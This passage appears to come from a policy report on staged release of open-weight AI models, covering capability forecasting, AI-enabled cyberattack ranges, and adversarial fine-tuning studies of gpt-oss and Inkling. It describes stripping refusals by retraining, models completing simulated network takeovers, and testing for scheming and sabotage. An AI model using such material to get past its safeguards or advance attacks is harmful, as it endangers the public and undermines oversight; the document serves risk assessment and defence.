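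Snell and colleagues fitted this curve using saved versions of a 3-billion-parameter model and checked it against 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. On all four benchmarks, the forecast was within 0.1 nats (the unit of loss) of the true threshold. They then left out the later versions to measure how early the method would have worked. On MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it worked using models trained with about a quarter of the compute needed for the ability to appear. On the other two benchmarks, which cover common sense and grammar, it needed models trained with about half that compute.

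A fourfold increase in compute is small. Compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of training text, so doubling both reaches the limit of the fourfold range. Snell and colleagues contrast this range with the thousandfold range that OpenAI reported for GPT-4, on abilities that its smaller models already showed to some degree.

An error of 0.1 nats can also mean a large error in model size. In a further experiment, Snell and colleagues used Llama 2 models to forecast success on APPS, a difficult programming benchmark on which the largest of them, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of problems. They estimated that the ability would appear after a further improvement of 0.15 nats, which they converted to a model with about 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion). They had no model of that size to check. In that conversion, 0.15 nats corresponds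 to a model more than four times the size, so an error of 0.1 nats, which their standard for success allows, could put the required size off by a factor of nearly three.

Chance differences between training runs also make predictions from smaller models less certain. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models hundreds of times on the same task, changing only the random seed, which sets the model's starting weights and the order of its data. One task was to add numbers longer than any in the training data. At some sizes, the runs split into a group that learned to do this and a group that mostly failed. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size, but someone who trained only one model at each size could see a sudden jump or a smooth trend, depending on the seeds.

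Their experiment on larger models was less direct, because training a language model many times from scratch costs too much. They reset the upper layers of two Qwen2.5 models 80 times each and continued training on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, some runs of the half-billion-parameter model scored near zero because they never learned the answer format, while the rest scored at or above chance. The 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently scored at or above chance. The split between the smaller model's runs remained when they measured loss instead of accuracy, so the scoring method did not cause it. They measured variation between runs at only two sizes and did not forecast results for a third.

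In a staged release, finding that one small model lacks a dangerous ability doesn't show that models of its size can't acquire it. If, for example, half of all training runs at a given size would produce the ability, a developer who does one run has an even chance of missing it. With five runs, that chance falls to about 3%. Repeating training costs much less for the smallest models than for the largest, so a developer can afford this check at the sizes where it is most likely to give an early warning.

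Forecasts can fail on ordinary benchmarks as well. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data on predicting larger models' task performance from smaller models' loss. After a suitable transformation of the scores, a straight line fitted closely in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experimental setup could completely change the trend. The 39% figure measures how often the expected pattern holds, not how far off a particular forecast will be, and the S-shaped curves above are a different method. The result is still a reason not to trust a forecast just because the same technique worked on another task.

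Researchers could also check most of the successful forecasts against models that already had the ability, which a developer may not be able to do. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues still described a practical theory for predicting emergent capabilities as elusive. They also said it was unresolved whether harmful abilities can emerge from harmless training data, so a developer can't rule out such abilities in the next larger model just because it filtered the data.

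*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should set more conservative capability triggers for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because fewer controls remain after release. Forecasts based on a smaller model can also be wrong, which is another reason for conservative triggers. A developer that forecasts a range for the next model's capabilities should compare the dangerous end of that range with its limit, and use the central estimate only to plan tests.

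### What the GPT-2 family showed

The staged release of GPT-2 offers a way to check this kind of extrapolation. Solaiman and colleagues report two sets of measurements by model size. In Cornell's surveys, 200 people per model each read and rated one machine-written news story. OpenAI also trained detectors on text from one GPT-2 model and tested them on text from all four models.

| Parameters | Average credibility, from 1 to 10 | Accuracy of a detector trained on the smallest model | Accuracy of a detector trained on the largest model |
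|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | not tested | 99.3% | 96.9% |
| 355 million | 6.07 | 96.6% | 96.7% |
| 774 million | 6.72 | 90.9% | 96.6% |
| 1.5 billion | 6.91 | 79.3% | 96.0% |

A detector that guessed at random would be right 50% of the time. The detection figures are for text written with nucleus sampling, which picks each word from only the most likely candidates, and both detectors were trained on such text.

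Credibility rose quickly and then levelled off. If OpenAI had extrapolated from the two middle models, assuming that each doubling in size added the same amount, it would have forecast about 7.3 for the largest model instead of 6.91, which errs on the side of caution. A propagandist can generate many stories and keep the best, so the highest scores matter as well as the average. Nineteen of the 200 readers gave a story from the largest model full marks on all three parts of the score, compared with 14 for the 774-million-parameter model. The survey was too small to show whether this difference was real, and every story started from the same opening sentence about the seizure of a North Korean ship.

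Generated text became harder to detect as the models got larger. A detector trained only on text from the first published model would have been almost perfect on that model's text but wrong about one time in five on the last model's. A simpler detector that OpenAI released in May 2019 also fell from 88% accuracy on the smallest model's text to 74% on the largest's when the models' word choice was unrestricted.

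The step from 774 million to 1.5 billion parameters therefore looked small by one measure and large by the other. A developer needs a separate forecast for each result that could change its decision. The detector results also suggest an easy precaution, which is to publish samples from larger models before releasing their weights. OpenAI's detector trained on the largest model worked well on all four sizes. OpenAI published samples from the larger models in May, months before their weights, which let other people build defences in advance.

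GPT-2 is an easy test of extrapolation, though, because even the smaller models could write readable English. The larger ones improved on that ability, and the measurements don't cover any ability that the smaller models lacked.

### What else changes between sizes

Models in the same family often differ in more than size. Developers train a model further after its initial training, for example to follow instructions, and the same method can have opposite effects at different sizes. In one set of results that Wei and colleagues collected, instruction training made models worse at 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only at around 100 billion. Other researchers soon got it to work in smaller models of a different design. A developer that tests small models after this kind of training may therefore underestimate how much the training will improve the next, larger model. The gain is sometimes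 predictable, and Ruan and colleagues used weaker models to forecast how much stronger ones would benefit from writing out their reasoning before answering mathematics questions.

Distillation (training a small model on a larger model's outputs) also complicates the comparison. The small model's abilities then depend partly on what the larger model learned, so it may do better than its size and training data would suggest. If only some models in a family are distilled, a curve through their scores mixes the effect of size with the effect of distillation. Snell and colleagues warn that their forecasts may not carry over to distilled models, because the models they tested differed mainly in size and amount of training data.

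Tools can change a task by reducing the number of steps the model could get wrong. In the earlier example, a model with a success rate of 0.95 per step completes a 32-step task 19% of the time. If it can hand half the steps to a program that never makes mistakes, it has only 16 steps left to get right, and its success rate rises to 44%. A smaller model that can't operate the program gets none of that benefit. Developers should therefore test every size with the tools that users will have, including tools the smaller models use badly.

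Refusals can hide how much capability grows with model size. Suppose three models of increasing size each complete 5% of a set of harmful tasks as released, because the developer has trained them to refuse. With the refusals removed, they complete 10%, 25% and 50%. The difference between the two versions, known as the safety gap, grows from 5 to 45 percentage points. Since anyone who downloads the weights can remove the refusals, the developer should base its forecast on the scores without them.

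## When a model becomes useful for misuse, and how large a step may be

A developer can forecast a model's test scores correctly and still misjudge how much harm someone could do with it. A harmful project often has several steps that must all succeed, so a model may add almost nothing to the chance of success until it can help with the hardest step.

Suppose a project has five steps, and a novice has a 90% chance of completing each of the first four and a 1% chance of completing the fifth. The project then has a 0.66% chance of success. A model that makes the first four steps certain raises that chance to 1%. A stronger model that also gives the novice a 50% chance at the fifth step raises it to 50%.

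Suppose that ten novices try the project during each stage of a release. With the weaker model, there is a 90% chance that all ten fail, compared with 94% if they had no model. With the stronger model, about five of the ten would succeed. Even a developer that could see every attempt made with the weaker model would learn very little about how much the stronger one would help.

The hardest step is not the same for everyone. An expert with a 90% chance of success at each of the five steps would succeed 59% of the time alone and 90% of the time with the weaker model. Some harms, such as spam, may have no hard step, in which case a slightly better model is slightly more useful. The absence of misuse is more informative for these harms.

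### Finding the hardest step

Tse and colleagues recommend focusing particularly on bottleneck capabilities, the ones that most directly determine whether a harmful outcome is possible. An overall score can hide whether a model has them. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a benchmark of 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Models get credit for partial progress towards a working attack, and Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. But Kimi K3 never reached the final milestone, which is running code of the attacker's choice on the target. The strongest models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

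A bottleneck can also remain while other abilities improve. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a sharp increase in cyber capability overall but almost no change in evasion, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%.

Sometimes the hard part is combining the steps. According to Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, models commonly do well on single tasks, such as writing code or analysing a network, but fail when they have to carry out several in sequence or recover from their own errors. A developer therefore needs to test whole projects as well as single tasks.

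### A simulated attack on a corporate network

AISI's 32-step network attack, The Last Ones, is a test of this kind. It runs from reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Models get up to 100 million tokens per attempt. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first time any model had completed the whole attack.

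| Model | Average steps reached, out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 11 | none reported |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, as tested in April | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Strongest US models by July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 and 7 of 10 |

Every model before Mythos Preview had completed zero attacks, but Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, was already getting halfway on average. Counting steps therefore gave a warning that counting only complete attacks would have missed. Ten failures are also weak evidence by themselves, because a model with a 10% chance of completing the attack would fail ten times in a row 35% of the time.

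The averages also suggest that some steps are harder than others. Mythos Preview completed about 220 steps across its ten attempts, including 96 in the three complete attacks. The other seven attempts averaged about 18 steps, not much more than Opus 4.6. Kimi K3's nine incomplete attempts averaged about 15. These results would fit a group of difficult steps near the middle followed by easier ones, although averages can't show where each attempt stopped.

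Step counts were much less useful for predicting when a model would complete an attack. Kimi K3 averaged only one step more than Opus 4.6, yet it completed the attack once. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, and AISI could not tell whether it lacked the skill for a particular step or the ability to keep a long operation going. A developer running a test like this should record what stopped each attempt, because these two problems would call for different forecasts.

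The model can also change without a new release. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a version saved at a different point in its development) completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. It was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. With ten attempts each, chance could explain some of the increase on the first range, but it is less likely to explain the result on the second. A developer should test the exact version whose weights it intends to publish.

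Completing the range shows that a model can attack a small, weakly defended network once someone has given it a way in. The simulated network has no active defenders, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. Better-defended networks may be a further threshold. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently exploit serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that tests now probably need active defenders, although adding them makes the tests much more complex and expensive.

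### If usefulness rises gradually

The alternative to a sudden threshold is that a model's chance of completing a long task rises smoothly as the model improves. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that it completes half the time. A simple curve for its chance of success is:

success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For a 20-hour task, with illustrative values:

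| 50% time horizon | Success if b = 0.5 | Success if b = 1 | Success if b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 18% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 4 hours | 31% | 17% | 4% |
| 16 hours | 47% | 44% | 39% |

If b = 1, a model with a one-hour horizon completes the 20-hour task about one time in 20, so its release could give some warning. If b = 2, it almost never succeeds, and the change from failing the task to completing it looks more like a threshold.

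The slope therefore affects how much a developer can learn from a stage with no successful attacks. Suppose people using the one-hour model attempt 50 such attacks, and the developer would notice any that succeeded. If b = 1, there is a 9% chance that all 50 fail, so seeing no successes would be fairly good evidence that the model is less capable than the developer feared. If b = 2, the chance is 88%, so the developer would learn almost nothing from seeing no successes.

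An evaluator can estimate b by also measuring the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. Then b = log 4 / log(h/h₈₀), where h₈₀ is this 80% horizon, so b is 1 if the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon and 2 if it is half. But the estimate's accuracy depends on the long tasks in the test suite. AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. AISI says its tasks are too short to show how sharply the latest models' reliability would fall on longer ones, so nobody can yet use these results to estimate b for the models where it matters most.

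The curve also treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard, but a 20-hour task of familiar work may be easier for a model than a one-hour task that depends on a skill it lacks. A developer can use the curve to plan its tests but still needs to check the hardest step separately.

### Repeated attempts

A model that rarely succeeds at a task may still be useful to someone who can keep trying. At 80% reliability per step, a 32-step task succeeds only 0.08% of the time. But if attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance of success per attempt. When p is 0.08%, 1,000 attempts give about a 55% chance of at least one success.

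That figure depends heavily on the attempts being independent. Suppose instead that one target in ten has a weakness the model can exploit in 0.8% of attempts, and that the model can't break into the other nine. The average success rate is still 0.08%, but 1,000 attempts on a randomly chosen target now have only a 10% chance of success, because more attempts don't help against a target the model can't break into. An attacker who can spread the attempts over many targets has a better chance of success.

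A model's success also depends on how computing power is divided among its attempts. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared one long attempt with several shorter ones under the same total token budget. Several shorter attempts helped most on questions that a model answers without tools, and least on tasks such as programming, where it acts in an environment that keeps its changes. A network attack is closer to the programming tasks, so an attacker might need full-length attempts. At the prices AISI used, 1,000 attempts at AISI's range would cost about $85,000 with Opus 4.6 and $1,190 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker model.

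An attacker also needs to recognise success. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Performance rose by 9 percentage points without feedback, and by 25 points when models were told whether each answer was right. Someone trying to break into a computer can often see whether an attempt has worked, though a failed attempt can alert the defenders. Someone following instructions for making a chemical may have to buy the materials and do the work before finding out, so each failure takes more time and money.

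The same arithmetic applies to harmful answers that a model almost always refuses to give. A small trial may not produce one, while a release that handles millions of requests could produce many. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to forecast this from a small sample:

1. Take a sample of requests and estimate, for each, the probability p that the model's answer shows the harmful behaviour. This probability can be above zero even if no answer has shown it yet.
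2. Convert each probability to a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores.
3. Fit a straight line relating those scores to the logarithm of how rare they are in the sample.
4. Extend the line to the number of requests expected after release.

Along this line, −log p shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the most effective request has a 0.01% chance of working in a sample of 100 and a 0.1% chance in a sample of 1,000. The forecast is then about 0.6% for 10,000 requests and 2% for 100,000. To find the chance that at least one answer is harmful, the developer multiplies the chances that each request fails and subtracts the product from one.

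Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. In tests of the most effective request, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Most of these experiments measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence, because measuring every useful answer would have taken much more computation.

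A tenfold margin is wide, but it may be narrow enough to distinguish a risk of one in a million from one in a thousand. The larger problem is that the method assumes later requests will resemble the sample. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adjust their requests as they learn what works. They also forecast more use of the same model, not the behaviour of a stronger one. The method suits a hosted model that is about to reach more users, but it is a poor guide to the risk of publishing weights, because users who can remove the refusals don't need to find a rare request that gets past them.

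### Choosing the size of a step

To keep the next model's entire predicted range of capability below the level where it becomes useful for misuse, a developer has to use the same scale for what the current model can do, how much the next one is likely to gain, and how wrong that forecast could be.

Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that a developer won't publish any model with more than a 20% chance of completing a 20-hour attack. Rearranging the time-horizon curve gives the corresponding limit:

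h = t × (P/(1 − P))^(1/b), where P is the highest acceptable chance of success.

With b = 1, the limit is a 50% time horizon of 5 hours. If the developer's forecasts have been wrong by up to a factor of two, its central forecast for the next model must be no more than 2.5 hours. If its latest published model has a one-hour horizon, the next can be forecast to have a horizon up to 2.5 times as long. If that model turns out to have a two-hour horizon, the next step can be only 1.25 times. The steps get smaller as the models approach the limit, and eventually the developer has to forecast more accurately or stop publishing.

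The limit depends heavily on the slope, b, and the number of attempts. With b = 0.5, the limit falls from 5 hours to 1.25, and with b = 2 it rises to 10. If an attacker can make ten independent attempts and the developer wants the chance of any success to stay below 20%, the limit with b = 1 is 27 minutes, which the one-hour model would already exceed. A developer that doesn't know the slope or the number of attempts should calculate the limit for several plausible values and plan around the lowest limit.

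A forecast's margin of error should reflect how wrong earlier forecasts were, not just how well a curve fits old data. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the cyber time horizon was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Over nine months, the horizon would grow by a factor of 2.2 at the earlier rate and 3.8 at the later one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend. A developer that had allowed only for the statistical error in one of those trends could have unexpectedly crossed its limit.

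Developers should measure steps by capability, since two models of the same size can differ greatly in what they can do. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that gains increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, including letting a model use more computing power to produce an answer. In 2019, OpenAI increased the number of parameters two- to threefold at each step but set no limit on what the next model could do, so the size of those steps alone can't show whether they were small enough.

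Capability scores depend on how many tokens the evaluator allows. McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the limit on FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on average, while extending an already large limit on a programming benchmark added less than one point. All ten models they studied on short cyber challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens. Newer models usually gained more from high limits, so comparing two generations at a low limit can understate the step between them. A developer should compare its models at the same limits, including one as high as a well-funded attacker could afford.

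The size of a step also depends on what else changes. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts after any material change in training data, later training, architecture, tools or the form of release. Under this rule, a new stage can count as a step even if it uses the same model as the last one. Giving users a set of hacking tools, or letting them fine-tune the model, could get the model past the hardest part of a project even though its original weights are unchanged.

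If the predicted range for the next model crosses the limit, the developer can still train the model and test it privately. This replaces the forecast with a direct measurement, leaving only the test's own error. If the test shows that the model is safely below the limit, the developer can publish it. Small steps matter most for a developer that has committed to publishing before it can make that measurement.

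## Commissioned studies that retrain the model to do harm

Even a direct test can understate what people could do with published weights. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored about 0% on a set of long questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer them. After OpenAI trained it not to refuse and trained it further on biology and web browsing, it scored above the expert baseline of about 20%.

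A score for the model as shipped is only a lower bound on what an attacker can get from it, since anyone who downloads the weights can do at least that well. An adversarial fine-tuning study estimates the upper bound. The developer, or a team it hires, retrains the model to remove refusals or raise a dangerous capability, then measures what it can do. The result is a reasonable upper bound for attackers with less skill, money and time than the testers, but it only raises the lower bound for stronger attackers.

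A model's refusals count for little in estimating the harm it could do after release, because a few dozen steps of retraining can undo safety training, as Casper and colleagues report. When outside testers attacked defences meant to resist retraining, the best lasted only several hundred steps. Even thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* calls worst-case testing after adversarial fine-tuning a crucial step for open-weight releases. Yet in March 2026 Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such a study before release. Thinking Machines reported another that summer, for Inkling.

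### How OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss dangerous

OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how, before the release, the company tried to make the larger model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The study left out AI self-improvement, the third category OpenAI tracks, because the model was far from the danger level and a little more training was unlikely to close the gap.

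The study simulated an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget of, for example, seven figures in US dollars. It assumed that this attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch. The cost of the study is unpublished.

The seven-figure budget is large compared with the cost of the original model. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, that is $4.2 million, also a seven-figure sum. The assumption that the attacker couldn't build such a model therefore depends more on the attacker lacking expertise and data than on lacking money.

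The retraining used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and training favours the attempts that score well. Rewarding compliance brought refusals close to zero without harming the model's general abilities. For biology, OpenAI then trained the model on specialist questions and on using a web browser. For cybersecurity, it used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed system to find hidden text. It kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

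Wallace and colleagues compared the result with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. In biology, they used a version of o3 without refusals. They published most scores only as charts, but the text and the model card give the expert baselines and the models' ranking.

| Biology test | Expert baseline | Retrained gpt-oss against experts | Retrained gpt-oss against open models |
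|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions on creating biological threats | about 20% | above | within the margin of error of all three |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 80% for the experts' most common answers | below | about level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published lab protocols | 54% | below | slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Finding errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | below | better than all three |

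Every model also scored below the median expert's 42% on the published protocols. The retrained model did worse than o3 on every biology test except the multiple-choice one, where Wallace and colleagues reported it one point ahead. In the model card, o3 scored higher on that test. The study used a near-final version of gpt-oss, while the card used the released one, and a one-point difference in either direction is too small to matter.

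Retraining achieved much less in cybersecurity. On the professional-level challenges, the improvement was within the margin of error, and the retrained version scored 3 percentage points below o3, according to the model card. Without hints, no model completed any of the five simulated network attacks. Other methods of improving the model's performance added at most four points.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to the browser. Neither helped with hacking, because the original model never refused the cyber tasks and the retrained one didn't try to browse in 74% of attempts. The retrained model usually failed because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or abandoned promising approaches. These weaknesses are general, so better software for running the model could raise its hacking scores without further training on hacking.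 The cyber result is therefore likely to go out of date sooner than the biology result.

### How the result entered the decision

OpenAI judged the model against the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches this level in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help that enables them to create a known biological threat. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below this level, so a retrained gpt-oss that scored below o3 overall should also be below that level. This reasoning depends on whether OpenAI judged o3 correctly and whether the tests rank models correctly by how dangerous they are.

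OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the study and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High in either field. OpenAI also concluded that publication would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Wallace and colleagues say that these findings contributed to the decision to publish, which also took threat models and safeguards into account.

The estimated marginal risk of releasing OpenAI's model fell during testing. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, found that the retrained model scored about 3 to 5 points higher on average than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. Other companies then released Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2, and OpenAI found in its own follow-up tests that both were competitive with the retrained model. OpenAI's model therefore added less to what was publicly available, although it was no less dangerous than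 before.

### What outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to review the method. They made 22 recommendations. OpenAI says it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers marked as urgent.

The review improved the study. o3 had beaten the experts on the three other biology tests in use at the time, so the test of published protocols could decide whether a model counted as High. METR (2025) had therefore asked for checks on that test. OpenAI fixed an earlier version of the test that had overestimated performance and reran all the models. It also added training data that more closely resembled the test. Either problem could have changed the conclusion, because the faulty test could make the model look too dangerous and the missing data could make it look too safe.

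But OpenAI limited the reviewers' recommendations to ones it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether the company should publish the weights. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's account of the review. METR says this did not alter its conclusions, though at OpenAI's request it removed a reference to differences between the draft paper and the published one.

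The reviewers also could not see what result would have stopped the release. METR asked for clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it had registered thresholds for biology and chemistry internally in advance, but it did not share them, its reasoning or the registration procedure. This may be better than its practice with GPT-2, when it published no criterion for halting, but outsiders still can't tell how close gpt-oss came to failing.

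### What Thinking Machines reported about Inkling

Thinking Machines released Inkling on 15 July 2026 and Inkling-Small on 30 July. The company retrained both models to comply with harmful requests, then ran these "helpful-only" variants on its tests of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber capability. It says the variants provided no new uplift on these tasks and remained comparable to existing open-weight models.

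The company calls this a fine-tuning study to elicit worst-case capabilities. However, the training it describes removes refusals, and the company doesn't mention training the models to be better at biology or hacking, which OpenAI did with gpt-oss. A study that only removes refusals shows what a model can already do, so its result is likely to be further below the true worst case than that of a study that also trains those skills.

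Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release:

- Scale AI looked for general misuse and violations of the company's rules for the model.
- Handshake AI tested how it treats vulnerable users, including on suicide, eating disorders and child safety.
- FAR.AI tested dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- Apollo Research tested for scheming, sabotage and awareness of being evaluated.

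Thinking Machines reports that none of the four found capabilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond existing open-weight models or, where relevant, safeguards meaningfully weaker than those models have. It does not say whether any of them tested the helpful-only variants. FAR.AI's result would be much less informative for a decision about weights if it came only from the model that still refuses.

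Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) and *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) don't give scores for the dangerous-capability tests. The company also didn't publish its training budget for the variants or name the open models it compared them with on those tests. It did publish scores on refusal tests, such as Inkling's 98.6% on StrongREJECT, but these measure a safeguard that anyone with the weights can remove. The programmer Simon Willison observed that the Inkling card was much shorter than he had come to expect from American AI companies.

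The conclusion may well be right. Inkling scored below several other open models on general reasoning and coding tests, so a large lead over them in dangerous fields would be surprising. But readers can't check the result, and other developers can't use it as a baseline for their own models.

### Attackers with more money, more time or better tools

The testers' budget limits what a study can rule out. As an illustration, suppose a retrained model scores 45 after $1 million of training, the danger level is 50, and each tenfold increase in spending adds 3 points. An attacker would need about $46 million to reach the danger level. If each tenfold increase adds 6 points instead, the attacker would need only about $6.8 million. A study at a single budget can't distinguish these cases, so a developer should test the model at several budgets and publish the trend.

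Time has a similar effect. If better methods halve the cost of a given improvement every year, an improvement that costs $6.8 million today will cost $1 million in less than three years, and the weights will still be available. The margin below the danger level therefore has to be large enough to last as long as people keep using the model.

An attacker can also spend money on repeated attempts. Wallace and colleagues estimated the chance of success after k attempts with the formula:

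success = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α is less than 1 when attempts tend to fail for the same reason. For example, if p is 10%, 100 independent attempts (α = 1) will almost always include at least one success, but if α is 0.5, the chance of at least one is 65%. The researchers fitted the curve to their results and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. They thought this number of attempts might be practical for a well-funded attacker searching open-source code for flaws, but would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

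The study also had gaps that a determined attacker might fill. Wallace and colleagues had no training examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, used fairly simple tools, and did not restore the hazardous documents OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Casper and colleagues add that worst-case research has focused on fine-tuning, although people can also weaken a model's safeguards by merging it with another model, deleting parts of it or compressing it. Testing every combination would cost too much, and nobody yet knows which ones a study can safely skip.

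### Documents the model never saw in training

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data makes a model harder to retrain for harm. The UK AI Security Institute reports that in joint research with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, filtering was over ten times more effective at resisting adversarial fine-tuning than defences added after training. But the details of the filtering seem to matter, because gpt-oss had about half as much of some kinds of biology data as OpenAI's o4-mini, yet the two did about equally well in biology with refusals removed from both.

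Even effective filtering doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues tested a model that knew little about biological threats because of filtering. According to Casper and colleagues, it could still answer questions about them when given a text containing the answer, such as a scientific paper.

An attacker could therefore give the model the missing knowledge without retraining it. How much this would help is uncertain. A textbook answers some questions directly, but a long project also requires knowing what to look for, and human experts are better than novices at searching in their own field. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of whether large models show the same difference.

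A worst-case study should include search tools and relevant documents. OpenAI's biology tests partly did this by including a browser. But no study can include all the papers, search tools and software that people will combine with the model after its release. If the retrained model passes only because it lacks some piece of knowledge, the developer should expect the result to hold only until somebody provides that knowledge.

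A study also can't show whether anyone will try to use the model for harm or how much it would help a real novice. Monitoring can address the first question, but the second requires trials with people.

A model that fails such a study provides stronger evidence than one that passes, because testers who get it to perform a dangerous task reliably have shown that it can be done, whereas a better team might still succeed where they did not. Clear passes may also become rare. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites Anthropic's report in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out that its closed model Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately funded state weapons programmes.

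### Describing the attacker before the test

Zhang argues that evaluators often leave their assumptions about attackers vague, which makes results hard to interpret or compare. The proposal, a master's project at Tsinghua University, asks developers to describe an attacker by six attributes before testing begins:

- technical sophistication
- prior knowledge of the field
- organisational capacity
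- operational infrastructure
- financial capacity
- time horizon

Each attribute has several levels, which Zhang draws from research on terrorism, biosecurity and cybersecurity. Defining the attacker in advance is like registering an analysis plan before a medical trial. The developer can't later dismiss a worrying result by deciding that no real attacker would spend so much.

OpenAI describes its simulated attacker's skills, infrastructure, data and money, but sets no limit on how long the attacker can work. This attacker is also very different from the novice in the definition of High. Both can be part of the same threat, because a skilled group could retrain the model and share the result with people who couldn't have done it themselves. Tse and colleagues warn that a single modification can reach many users this way. A developer therefore needs at least two profiles, one for the people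 who modify the model and one for the people who use it.

Retraining could make the model dangerous even if the people doing it intend no harm. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that extensively retrains the model for its own work and publishes the new weights. OpenAI's study did not cover this case, although such a company might have better data than most attackers.

In a staged release, Zhang's attacker profiles make a test result specific. A developer learns more from "No team with $1 million and six months could reach this level" than from "the model passed", and can also see when to repeat the test, for instance when the same work becomes cheaper. The profiles don't cover how many such attackers exist or how likely they are to act, and others must decide how much risk is acceptable.

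### Existing models or an absolute limit

Developers disagree about what to compare the retrained model with. Comparing it with existing open models shows how much risk publishing would add, while comparing it with an absolute limit shows whether the model is too dangerous regardless of what others have released.

Choosing between an absolute limit and a comparison rule can reverse a release decision. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that all models are retrained before they are scored on a dangerous-capability test. The absolute limit rules out any model that scores above 60, while the comparison rule rules out any model that scores more than 5 points above the best existing open model.

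| Situation | New model | Best existing open model | Comparison rule | Absolute limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer is ahead of other open models | 45 | 30 | withhold | publish |
| The developer is catching up with a dangerous model | 62 | 61 | publish | withhold |

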